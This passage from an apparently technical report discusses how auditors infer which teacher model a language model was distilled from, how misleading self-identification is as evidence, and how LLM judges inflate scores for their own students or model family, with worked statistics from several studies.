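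| Students used to fit the threshold | Students tested | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All controlled students | The same students | 85.5% |
| Controlled students on other base models | Students on an unseen base model | 82.9% |
| Controlled students of other teachers | Students of an unseen teacher | 60.5% |
| All controlled students | Public students of R1 | 53.6% |
| Other public students of R1 | The remaining public student | 92.9% |

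The threshold transfers well to new students of a familiar teacher, but it is only somewhat better than chance when the teacher is unfamiliar. Applied unchanged to the public models, it gave the right answer in 15 of 28 decisions.

The main reason is that the size of the signal depends much more on the teacher than on the student. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-3-8B supplied long reasoning, so their students probably had more unfamiliar style to learn than Llama 3.3 70B's. A threshold suited to the two reasoning teachers is therefore too high for Llama. Including Llama's students in the fitting lowers the threshold, which can let wrong candidates pass when a reasoning teacher is missing. When GPT-OSS was left out of the fitting, DistillDetect accepted a wrong teacher for four of its six students. Rawat and colleagues had only three teachers, so they call this explanation suggestive.

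Which teachers are easiest to detect also depends on the method. With grammatical patterns, before SCOUT's calibration, the average lead was 0.26 for Llama, 0.14 for Qwen and 0.06 for GPT-OSS. So an auditor can't assume that a teacher that is easy to detect with one method will be easy to detect with another. The safest approach is to train a few small students on the suspected teacher's answers and include them when fitting the threshold.

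### From a positive verdict to a probability

The chance that a positive verdict is right depends on three numbers: the detection rate $d$, the false acceptance rate $f$, and the prior $\pi$, which is the probability before the audit that the pool contains the student's teacher. Ignoring cases where the method picks the wrong candidate although the teacher is present, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{teacher} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

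SCOUT detected 18 of 19 mathematics students, or about 95%, and made no false acceptances in 19 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false acceptance rate would be $1 - 0.05^{1/19}$, or 14.6%.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 models, of which 200 learned from a candidate in the pool. With a detection rate of 95%, the method accepts the right teacher for 190 of them. With a false acceptance rate of 14.6%, it also accepts a candidate for 117 of the other 800. Only 190 of the 307 positive verdicts, or 62%, are right.

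The true false acceptance rate may be much lower. Here is how the probability changes with the rate and the prior, with detection fixed at 95%:

| Prior | False acceptance rate 14.6% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 50% | 83% |
| 20% | 62% | 83% | 96% |
| 50% | 87% | 95% | 99% |

An auditor who screens every new model should use a low prior. Purchase records or a developer's own statement can justify a higher one. The auditor has to choose the prior before seeing the result, and can't later count the same evidence as separate confirmation.

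The 14.6% upper limit may be too low, because the 19 students came from only three teachers and four base models. They cover ten pairings of teacher and base model, nearly all trained once on each of two prompt sets. If students from the same pairing always gave the same result, there would be only ten independent trials. The upper limit would then be 26%, and at that rate a positive verdict with a 20% prior would be right only 48% of the time.

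All 19 students also had a teacher that the researchers had removed from the pool. The rate may be different for models that were never distilled. Jang and colleagues repeated the mathematics test with 21 larger students, and SCOUT detected 20 of them at a threshold chosen afterwards to give no false acceptances. This is encouraging, but those students had the same three teachers.

With the same inputs, an abstention would lower the probability from 20% to 1.4%. That number would be misleading for most released models, because the 95% detection rate was measured on students audited right after distillation. If later training had reduced detection to 40%, the probability after an abstention would still be 15%.

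### Three open cases

Rawat and colleagues applied DistillDetect to three well-known models whose teachers, if they had any, are not established. They describe the results as preliminary.

Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, in March 2025. The researchers used QwQ-32B-Preview, from November 2024, as the earlier checkpoint. R1, released in January 2025, ranked first on both prompt sets, well ahead of the next candidate. This is the strongest of the three cases because the checkpoint is close to the tested model and R1 came out between the two.

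At least four of the other candidates (GPT-OSS-120B, o3 and two versions of Claude Opus) came out after QwQ-32B and can't have taught it. Of the candidates available in time, only R1 showed its full reasoning, so its text might have gained the most even if Alibaba had improved QwQ's reasoning by some other means. The preview version was already a reasoning model, so the subtraction should remove some of this effect, but nobody has measured how much. A fairer pool would include other reasoning models from before March 2025 that show their full reasoning.

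For R1, the checkpoint was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller base model. OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. On the test of unusual characters, R1 had a gap of 0.94, more than ten times the gaps of students known to have learned from o1.

The size of that gap depends heavily on the checkpoint, so it is less impressive than it looks. GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 0.83 with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, as the checkpoint, and 0.32 with the recent GPT-OSS-20B. An old checkpoint may simply be bad at predicting special characters, which would enlarge the gap for any modern model. DeepSeek-MoE-16B also differs from R1 in scale, general training and instruction tuning, and the subtraction can't separate those changes from distillation. The result is compatible with R1 having learned from o1 but doesn't establish it. One of the six researchers works at OpenAI, which also supported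 the study and has accused DeepSeek of copying its models, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The GPT-OSS case is the weakest. These models have no suitable earlier checkpoint, so GPT-2 XL stood in for one, and the comparison includes six years of changes in how language models write. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest. o1 ranked low, but DistillDetect underestimates it because OpenAI doesn't publish its full reasoning. GPT-OSS also had a large gap on the character test, but OpenAI made both o1 and GPT-OSS, so training data shared within the company could explain the gap without any outside teacher. Rawat and colleagues included this case mainly to show how the method behaves without a good checkpoint.

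### When a model gives another model's name

When a model gives a competitor's name as its own, users often treat the answer as an admission of lineage. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 called itself ChatGPT in five of eight answers, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem*. The same article reports that Google's Gemini-Pro had called itself Baidu's Wenxin when users asked in Chinese.

*Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that more than a third of 102 models tested with 32 prompts claimed to be another model at least once. In Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. If a third of undistilled models do this, then even if every distilled model did, one such answer would raise a 20% prior probability of distillation to only about 43%.

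A model can call itself ChatGPT for several reasons. The web contains many ChatGPT conversations, so a model can learn the name without anyone deliberately distilling ChatGPT. The name may also be a guess, or the hosting service might have passed the request to the other company's model. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) notes that many providers of models that misidentify themselves deny having reused another model, but have offered no substantial evidence.

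Distillation can also make a model give the wrong name for itself, even when the training data never mentions that name. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment in which teachers such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 1,000 everyday questions. The researchers dropped every example that named a model or a lab, then fine-tuned open models on the rest. The students often identified as GPT or Claude anyway. A developer who has filtered out the names therefore can't conclude that a wrong name came only from web contamination.

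Kimi K3, a Moonshot model, shows how hard this evidence is to weigh. In tests described in *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, K3 called itself Claude in four of ten runs on July 17, 2026, but in none three days later, perhaps because Moonshot had changed the service. Its style did not match Claude's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers to a set of honesty tests, while K3 used them in 11%.

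The same post cites more specific evidence from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. When he supplied the start of K3's answer, the model completed it with dated version names for Claude, which the real Claude models don't use for themselves. These names are harder to explain as a guess than "Claude" alone, but they could still have come from public text. The post says that K3's identity claims don't prove distillation.

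A model that names itself correctly may still have been trained on another model's outputs. Microsoft's Phi-4 was trained on GPT outputs, but in tests reported in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), it mostly said that Microsoft had developed it, alone or with OpenAI. Developers can also train a model to give the right name. Self-identification is therefore a good reason to add a candidate to the pool, but it shouldn't decide the verdict.

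### What an auditor can claim

The wording of a claim should match the evidence. Each row below assumes that the auditor has found nothing that contradicts the claim.

| Evidence | Defensible claim |
|---|---|
| The model names itself as X | X is worth testing as a candidate |
| X ranks first, but the auditor has no tested threshold | Of these candidates, X is the closest match |
| X passes a tested threshold on two prompt sets | The model resembles X or a close relative more than the other candidates |
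| The same, plus a reliable pre-distillation checkpoint that points to X and a test with X's relatives in the pool | Training on text from X or its relatives is the best-supported explanation |
| The same, plus independent records that the developer obtained X's outputs | The developer probably trained the model on X's outputs |
| Training data or the developer's documentation showing X's outputs | The developer trained the model on X's outputs |
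| The method abstains | The test found insufficient evidence for any of these candidates |

Agreement between SCOUT and DistillDetect is weaker evidence than it seems if both use the same pool of candidate teachers, since both can be wrong when the true teacher is missing from it. Account records provide a different kind of evidence because they don't depend on writing style. Anthropic linked accounts to DeepSeek's campaign through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. An auditor should count each original source only once. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation, so the article doesn't independently confirm it.

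Even the strongest claim in the table doesn't establish that the developer broke a contract. The developer may have had permission, or may have trained on a public dataset without knowing who wrote the answers.

### What to report

Another auditor should be able to repeat the work and see where it might have gone wrong. The report should include:

- the exact versions, release dates, hosts and settings of the student and every candidate, with any known relations among them;
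- the prompts, the date of collection, and whether the student may have trained on those prompts;
- the earlier checkpoint, if any, and the evidence that it predates the suspected distillation;
- every candidate's score on each prompt set, along with the winner's lead and the threshold;
- the known students used to set the threshold, and whether any had the suspected teacher;
- the results after removing the winner, adding its relatives and changing the method's main settings;
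- the number of detections and false acceptances in validation, with confidence intervals that allow for related students;
- the prior, the reasons for it, and the resulting probability for at least one higher and one lower prior;
- all abstentions and failed runs;
- any evidence from outside the text, listed separately with its original source;
- the auditor's financial or competitive interest in the verdict.

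## Score inflation when the judge is related to the training data

If a lineage audit indicates that a student probably learned from the judge or one of the judge's relatives, the evaluator needs to know how much this could raise the student's score. The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues' preference leakage experiments.

### The experiment

Li and colleagues sampled 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B separately on each set of answers, producing six student models. They started from the pretrained versions because the instruction-tuned ones might already have learned from another model's answers.

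The students trained from each base model form three pairs. The students in a pair had the same starting weights and prompts, so the only planned difference between them is which teacher wrote their training answers. The students answered the 500 questions in Arena-Hard and the 805 in AlpacaEval 2.0, two benchmarks in which a judge picks the better of two answers. All three teachers judged every pair. Two of them had each taught one of the students in the pair, and the third had taught neither.

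### What the leakage score measures

Let $W_{ii}$ be the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when its own teacher judges, and $W_{ij}$ the share it wins when the other student's teacher judges. Li and colleagues take the average of the two, $A = (W_{ii} + W_{ij})/2$, and measure how far the first lies above it in relative terms. This simplifies to

$$\frac{W_{ii} - A}{A} = \frac{W_{ii} - W_{ij}}{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}$$

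The preference leakage score is the mean of this quantity for the two students. For example, GPT-4o's Mistral student beat Gemini's on 55.1% of AlpacaEval questions with GPT-4o as judge and on 36.8% with Gemini as judge, so its value is 18.3/91.9, or 19.9%. Gemini's student won 63.2% with Gemini as judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, which gives 18.3/108.1, or 16.9%. Averaging the two values gives a score of 18.4%.

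If there are no ties, both numerators are the same gap, $g$. With $m$ as the average win rate of either student under the two judges, the score becomes

$$\frac{g}{4m(1-m)}$$

When $m$ is 50%, the denominator is 1 and the score equals the gap. Li and colleagues report an average score of 23.6% for this pair, which would then mean a student wins 61.8% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38.2% when the other does. If the student's true merit is 50%, each judge is off by 11.8 points, half the score.

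When one student is clearly better, the score exaggerates the gap. With an average win rate of 80%, a gap of 10 points gives a score of 15.6%.

The way ties are counted exaggerates the score further. Arena-Hard allows ties, but the score counts only outright wins. GPT-4o's Mistral student won 38.4% and tied 34.6% with GPT-4o as the judge, and won 18.2% and tied 39.8% with Gemini as the judge. The reported score is 28.7%. Counting each tie as half a win changes the win rates to 55.7% and 38.1%, which lowers the score to 17.7%.

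### Results by pair

The table lists the published scores, averaged over both benchmarks, next to the gaps in percentage points calculated from the win rates that Li and colleagues published in 2025. Ties count as half a win.

| Students | Teachers, who also judge | Leakage score | Gap on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Gap on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
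| Mistral 7B | Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 16.9 | 4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Gemini | 27.9% | 18.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Llama and Gemini | 21.9% | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | GPT-4o and Llama | 1.7% | 2.2 | 7.3 |

Four of the six pairs show heavy leakage, and the two that pair GPT-4o with Llama show almost none. The 7.3 points for the last pair on Arena-Hard may come from how the judges used ties. Llama called 52% of those comparisons ties and GPT-4o only 30%, and counting a tie as half a win pulls a win rate towards 50%.

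Li and colleagues conclude that Arena-Hard generally produces more leakage than AlpacaEval, perhaps because its questions are harder. But the average gap in percentage points is about 12 on both benchmarks.

They tested the Arena-Hard scores by resampling its questions 10,000 times. The four large scores were significantly above zero, but the two for GPT-4o and Llama were not. The test treats the questions as random but not the training of the students, so it doesn't show how much a score would change if the students were retrained. It also gives 7.4% for the Mistral students of Llama and Gemini, while the main results give 13.1% on the same benchmark.

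Rewriting the judge's prompt raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard and lowered it from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval. The large scores stayed positive under both wordings.

The effect also appears in Chinese. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on Chinese answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, then tested it on Chinese versions of the benchmarks. The average score was 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English. The increase came entirely from Arena-Hard, and the Chinese score was lower on AlpacaEval.

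### Closer and more distant relations

The judge in these pairs is the model that wrote the training data. Li and colleagues also varied this relation, using Mistral models as students and GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Writer is the judge's student, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
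| Writer is the judge's student, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the two inheritance rows, a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the answers used to train a new Mistral student, and the original teacher judged the new student. Leakage was almost as high as with direct teaching, even with new prompts. So even if an audit can't tell GPT-4o from its students, its result is still a good reason not to use GPT-4o as the judge.

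Family ties mattered less. In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The different-series test used older and weaker judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. A judge that often picks at random gives every student a win rate of about 50%, so the gap between two such judges is small even if each strongly favors its relatives. The different-series score of 2.8% may therefore partly reflect poor judging, and it doesn't show that a strong judge from a different series would have little bias.

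### Training method and share of the data

Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers produced the most leakage, at 23.6%. Li and colleagues also tried preference optimisation, first fine-tuning Mistral on human-written answers, then having each teacher choose the better of two responses to a prompt and training on those choices. This gave an average score of 5.2%. Placing four of a teacher's answers in the prompt, without any training, gave −2.7%.

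The 5.2% is some evidence that a judge can favour a student that learned the judge's choices but not its wording, which matters for cases such as DeepSeek's use of Claude to grade answers. But the effect is small and comes from one pair of teachers. Reinforcement learning with a model as grader, which is closer to what Anthropic described, might produce a larger or smaller effect.

In practice, a developer usually mixes one teacher's answers with other data. Li and colleagues replaced part of the 30,000 examples to set the teacher's share at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70%. They filled the rest with human writing in one version and with answers from many other models in another. Leakage rose with the teacher's share in both, and they found no threshold below which it was clearly absent. So an auditor who shows that a model was trained on *some* text from a teacher has not shown that the inflation will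 be large.

### Student size and question type

In February 2025, Li and colleagues concluded that larger students cause more leakage, because Qwen2.5 14B scored higher than Mistral 7B. But those two models differ in many ways besides size. In the version published at ICLR 2026, Li and colleagues trained 13 students from three model lines and reversed their conclusion.

| Model line | Scores, from smallest student to largest |
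|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B) | 26.8%, 24.5%, 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B) | 31.1%, 30.6%, 35.4%, 27.2%, 27.9% |
| Qwen3 (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B) | 31.8%, 30.2%, 24.1%, 25.7%, 25.6% |

Small students tend to leak more. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model can learn only the features that recur constantly, such as formatting. But most differences within a line are smaller than the ten-point change in an Arena-Hard score that one prompt change caused. All 13 scores are above 23%, so size is a poor reason to think a student is safe.

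Question type makes a bigger difference. GPT-4o sorted the questions into categories, and Li and colleagues calculated a score for each:

| Question type | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.7% |
| Business | 16.5% |
| Daily life | 17.2% |
| Science | 17.3% |
| Writing | 21.0% |
| Others | 23.8% |
| Programming | 31.4% |

They write at one point in their discussion that leakage is more significant for objective questions, but this is probably a slip, because the mathematics scores show the opposite and the rest of the passage is consistent with those scores. Programming is harder to place as subjective or objective. They class it as subjective because a problem can have several good solutions, yet running code often settles whether it works. Here the judge only read the code. If most of the programming questions came from Arena-Hard, that benchmark's treatment of ties would also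 raise the programming figure.

They also sorted the judges' reasons for their choices. The scores ranged only from 27.9% when the judge cited completeness to 32.4% when it cited fairness, with factual accuracy at 29.2%. Judges that cited accuracy favoured their students about as much as judges that cited other reasons, so telling a judge to attend to accuracy may do little to reduce the bias.

### Favour without recognition

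A judge might favour its student because it recognises the student's writing. To test this, Li and colleagues showed each judge an answer and asked whether it came from a model trained on the judge's own data. They also showed each judge two answers and asked which came from such a model. The judges did about as well as chance.

The students' responses nevertheless had distinct styles that a trained classifier could recognize. Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 80% of the responses from three students, one per teacher, and tested it on the rest. It identified the right student 82.4% of the time, compared with a third by chance. BERT had labelled examples to learn from and the judges had none, so their results aren't directly comparable.

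A judge can prefer a style without recognising it. It may rate an answer higher because the answer shares habits the judge learned in training. Li and colleagues tested this by removing either the style or the formatting from the students' answers, and each change cut the largest leakage from 17.5% to under 10%.

This is the best evidence that surface features account for much of the favouritism, but it probably overstates their share. Removing style makes answers more alike, so every judge has less basis for preferring one over another. Clear formatting can also make an answer better, so removing it can reduce real quality. Some leakage remained after style was removed, and content or less visible habits may explain part of it.

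Work on family preference suggests the same. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that controlling for how probable a judge finds each text reduced its preference for its own family by 61%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that blind self-preference disappeared on a selection task with no written style to judge.

An evaluator still can't predict the size of the inflation from the strength of a fingerprint. SCOUT can match a student to its teacher by grammatical patterns that remain after the formatting is removed, but those patterns may not affect a judge's scores at all. The scores may depend heavily on headings and bullet points, which many unrelated models use.

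### Leakage or different taste

Because both judges see the same two answers, the gap between the judges can't come from one student being better. It could still come from a difference in preferences that has nothing to do with training. Suppose Gemini gives higher scores to long answers with many bullet points. It will probably write such answers itself, its students will copy them, and Gemini will score those students higher. But it would equally favour a student of an unrelated teacher that writes the same way.

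The third judge, which has no student in the pair, gives a partial check. If GPT-4o favours a student because it taught that student, it should rate the student higher than the third judge does. This table shows the difference in percentage points on AlpacaEval, again calculated from the published win rates.

| Judge | Teacher of the opposing student | Third judge | Mistral students | Qwen students |
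|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | GPT-4o | Llama | +12.7 | +13.1 |
| Gemini | Llama | GPT-4o | +20.5 | +23.9 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama | +5.6 | +5.4 |
| GPT-4o | Llama | Gemini | −4.2 | −1.8 |
| Llama | GPT-4o | Gemini | +5.5 | +4.0 |
| Llama | Gemini | GPT-4o | −3.6 | −7.2 |

Only Gemini favours its own students against both opponents. GPT-4o and Llama each favour theirs against only one. All four large scores in the main experiment involve Gemini, so a single judge's unusual preferences could explain most of them.

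Gemini's involvement can't be the whole explanation for the leakage. When Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Claude was 10.4% with Mistral students and 11.7% with Qwen students. For Llama 3.3 and Claude, the scores were −3.5% and 0.9%, respectively. Leakage seems to depend heavily on which models are involved, and Llama 3.3 shows little sign of it.

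Human votes give a similar ranking. Three annotators compared the Mistral students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and a majority vote decided each comparison. Relative to these votes, Gemini overrated its own student by 12.8 points against GPT-4o's student and by 18.9 against Llama's. GPT-4o overrated its student by 5.4 and 5.8 points. Llama overrated its student by 3.0 points in one pair and underrated it by 10.1 in the other. With only 100 questions, a human win rate is uncertain by about ten points either way, so only Gemini's bias toward its own student is clear.

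The votes also show a bias that the leakage score can't detect. People preferred GPT-4o's student to Llama's on 62% of the questions, but GPT-4o preferred it on 68%, Llama on 72% and Gemini on 76%. The leakage score for GPT-4o and Llama is low because the two judges agree with each other, even though both may be overrating the same student.

A better test would subtract both the human preference and the preference of unrelated judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) does this for judges and related models without a training link, and finds a favour of 5 to 10 points in most cases and −7 in one. For preference leakage, the most useful addition would be a student that writes like the judge but has an unrelated teacher. If the judge favoured that student as much as its own, evaluators would do better to check similarity of style than ancestry. The effect of the teacher's share of the data doesn't distinguish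 style from ancestry, because a student that sees fewer of the teacher's answers also copies less of its style.

The distinction matters less to someone comparing two models today. A judge that scores one of them higher because of shared habits distorts the result, whether or not the judge was used to train that model.

### Evidence from leaderboards

Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in published rankings. AlpacaEval 2.0 used GPT-4 as the judge, and its rankings included Vicuna, a group of early open chat models trained on GPT outputs. On LMArena, people instead vote for the better of two answers.

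Li and colleagues compared 41 models that appear on both LMArena and AlpacaEval 2.0. On average, the Vicuna models ranked 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, as one would expect if GPT-4 favoured them.

This is weak evidence. The list contains three Vicuna models, so the average amounts to four places in total. A model can gain a place because a neighbour fell, and a trivial change is enough where scores are close. The two leaderboards also use different questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects for the length of answers. Any of these differences could easily affect three models from one line in the same way. Testing for leakage would require comparing many students of GPT models with similar models that had other teachers, using both GPT-4 and human voters as judges.

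The result suggests that inflation may have little effect on a broad ranking even when it has a large effect on a close comparison. Ten points of inflation in the weaker model's favor would reverse the order of two models with true win rates of 48% and 52%, but not if the stronger model wins 90% of the time.

### Tests on models of 2026

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 date from 2024, and judges have improved a great deal since. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on recent models in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, while building a coach for dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 practice scenarios with feedback. The researchers held back 200 for testing and fine-tuned two small models, Granite 4.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of the rest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the fine-tuned models' feedback on seven criteria.

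DeShong and colleagues reasoned that if Claude favoured students of its own family, its scores should rise relative to GPT's as the amount of Claude-written training data grew, and that this should happen for both students. They found this on none of the criteria. The difference between the judges' scores changed significantly in nine of the 14 combinations of student and criterion, three in the predicted direction and six in the opposite one. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, Claude's scores rose by 0.109 relative to GPT's for the Qwen student and fell by 0.053 for the Granite student.

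This is a reason to doubt that every related judge inflates scores by ten points, but the design could easily miss leakage. Claude supplied all the training data at every size, so the number of examples changed but Claude's share did not. Rawat and colleagues could identify a student's teacher after 32 examples. If a judge's favouritism appears that early, it would already have been at full strength in the smallest condition, and the comparison would show no growth.

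The study had no student that learned from a different teacher, so it lacked the comparison that Li and colleagues relied on. GPT-6.1 Sol was also an imperfect control because it scored several criteria much more strictly than the other judges. Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 are different models from one family, and Li and colleagues found much less leakage between such models than when the same model both taught and judged.

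Newer judges can still favour related models. In *GAUGE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 rated Claude agents higher than GPT-5.5 did, and its margin over GPT-5.5 was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents on a seven-point scale. The study did not test whether this favour extends to another company's model trained on Claude's answers. An evaluator can test this fairly cheaply by fine-tuning one copy of a small open model on the proposed judge's answers and a second copy on a rival's, then having the proposed judge, the rival and an unrelated model judge both copies.

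## Separating family preference from real quality

A judge that scores its relatives higher than other models may be biased, or the relatives may have given better answers. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *League of LLMs*, where eight models wrote programming questions for one another and scored one another's answers out of 100. No model scored itself. The three OpenAI models gave their own family's answers an average of 79.94 and all other answers an average of 70.94. For DeepSeek's two models, the gap was only 0.85.

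Guo and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI judges may favour their own family, but concede that the OpenAI models may just be good at reasoning. The other judges' scores help separate the two explanations. The averages below are calculated from the researchers' published scores.

| Family | Judges | Family's answers | Other answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own models | 79.9 | 70.9 | 9.0 |
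| OpenAI | All other models | 76.5 | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek | Its own models | 68.8 | 67.9 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek | All other models | 73.2 | 75.0 | −1.8 |

Judges from other companies also scored the OpenAI answers 7.0 points above the rest, so quality probably explains most of the gap, leaving 2.0 points for family preference. Other companies' judges scored DeepSeek's answers 1.8 points below the rest, while DeepSeek's own judges scored them 0.8 above, a difference of 2.6. DeepSeek, which had looked unbiased, therefore has the larger unexplained preference. Neither the 2.0 nor the 2.6 has a margin of error, and DeepSeek's figure depends on just two models judging each other, so which one is larger could easily be chance.

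### Comparing judges instead of candidates

*Who Judges Matters* turns this correction into an estimator. The study used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from all six pairs of families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. An answer scores 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and 0.5 if the verdict changed with the order of the answers.

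Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge family $j$ gives candidate family $c$. It has four parts:

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_j$ is judge $j$'s general leniency and $b_c$ is candidate $c$'s general strength. The interaction $\gamma_{jc}$ is what judge $j$ gives candidate $c$ beyond those terms. The $b_c$ terms sum to zero, and so do the interactions for each judge and for each candidate. In pairwise comparisons, one candidate's win is another's loss, so a judge can't be lenient to every candidate. That makes $\mu$ equal to 0.5 and each $a_j$ equal to zero.

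The obvious way to measure family preference is to compare a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three:

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \frac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

The result includes $b_f$, so a strong family makes its judge look biased and a weak family makes its judge look fair. The alternative is to keep the candidate fixed and compare its own family's judge with the other three judges:

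$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \frac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

All four judges evaluate the same answers, so the candidate's strength cancels out. The table shows both estimates in percentage points. The within-judge comparison is calculated from the published averages.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from other judges | Within one judge | Across judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
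| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 |

Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair when bias is measured within one judge, but they favour their families equally when it is measured across judges. The within-judge estimates correlated at 0.95 with the families' ability, as estimated from their win records. The corrected estimates correlated at −0.24, which is close to nothing with only four families.

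All four corrected estimates are significantly above zero, and the average over families is 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The size is less certain than that interval suggests. It ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 ways of analysing the data, and fell to 3.7 when the researchers removed the Qwen judge. Changing the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts. Counting these as ties prevents position bias from being mistaken for family preference, but also discards any real preference in those pairs. On the pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points, though a disproportionate share of those pairs came from the more consistent judges.

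The researchers also checked whether human judgments of quality could explain the lift. Two annotators who didn't know the source of the answers agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, with a modest Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.48. Adding their labels to a regression changed the same-family coefficient only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382.

This is weaker support than it seems. The annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs, and the design made quality uncorrelated with kinship, because every answer, good or bad, was related to exactly one of the four judges. Even a perfect measure of quality therefore couldn't have explained much of the coefficient.

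Like any gap between judges, these estimates can't establish which judge is right.

### Judges that give absolute scores

If judges mark answers as right or wrong instead of comparing them, a judge can be lenient to everybody, so $a_j$ no longer disappears. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had nine models judge answers to 3,800 medical questions. Five of the judges had also written answers. For each answer, the researchers took the related judge's verdict and subtracted the average verdict of judges from other families.

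Four of the five models marked their own answers correct more often than unrelated judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The exception was Qwen3-4B, which marked its own answers correct less often, by 4.4 points. In five of six pairings, judges also marked answers from another model in their family correct more often, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct less often, by 6.2 points.

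These differences can come from a judge's leniency but not from answer quality. A judge that marks all models' answers correct 10 points more often than its peers do would appear to favour itself by 10 points. Subtracting the gap between the judge and its peers on unrelated models' answers corrects for this, as in the comparison of OpenAI and DeepSeek above.

### Checking verdicts against the truth

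To find out which judge is wrong, researchers need questions with known answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used two benchmarks that a program can score. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with unit tests, which check whether code gives the right output. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas". Twelve models answered the prompts and then judged whether each answer met each criterion, one at a time.

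For judge $J$ and answering model $G$, the overestimation rate is the share of $G$'s failures that $J$ wrongly passes:

$$O(J,G) = \frac{\text{criteria that } G \text{ failed and } J \text{ marked as met}}{\text{criteria that } G \text{ failed}}$$

The overestimation ratio is $O(J,J)$ divided by the average of $O(J,G)$ over models from other families. A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. The table gives the rates used to calculate six of the ratios.

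| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 36.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 16.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 13.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 | 15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 19.9 |
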